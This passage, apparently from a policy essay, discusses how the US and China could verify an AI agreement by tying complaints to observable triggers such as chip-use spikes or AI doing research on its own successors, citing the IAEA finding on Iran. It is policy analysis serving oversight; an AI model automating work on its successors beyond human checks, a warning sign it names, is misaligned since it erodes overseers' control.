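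The best reply is that the U.S. and Chinese governments can tie most complaints to things they can check. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that they need to agree only on what would be catastrophic, on warning signs, and on the development steps that each would slow or pause if those signs appeared. The signs could include a sudden increase in chip use or AI doing much more of the research on its own successors. Wagman, who used to chair the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating detectable and the consequences serious enough that each side has reason to comply.

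In the layered design, a formal complaint would have to cite an unreported training run, a failed test or an incident. Suspicion about the other side's purpose would justify a request for talks but no penalty. The IAEA's finding against Iran in June 2025 likewise rested on poor cooperation with inspectors, not on proof of a bomb. That precedent is also a warning, because the bombing of Iran began the next day.

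Clear wording does not stop accusations when nobody can check the facts, as the dispute over very small nuclear tests shows. Some of Wagman's warning signs would be hard to check too. A foreign government may be able to estimate how many chips a company has bought, but it would struggle to find out how much of the company's research is done by AI.

Washington and Beijing could therefore begin with triggers each can observe from outside, and use the broad duty only to call consultations. That would limit reckless accusations, but the distilled model would probably go unnoticed until somebody published a test result for it or used the model in an attack.
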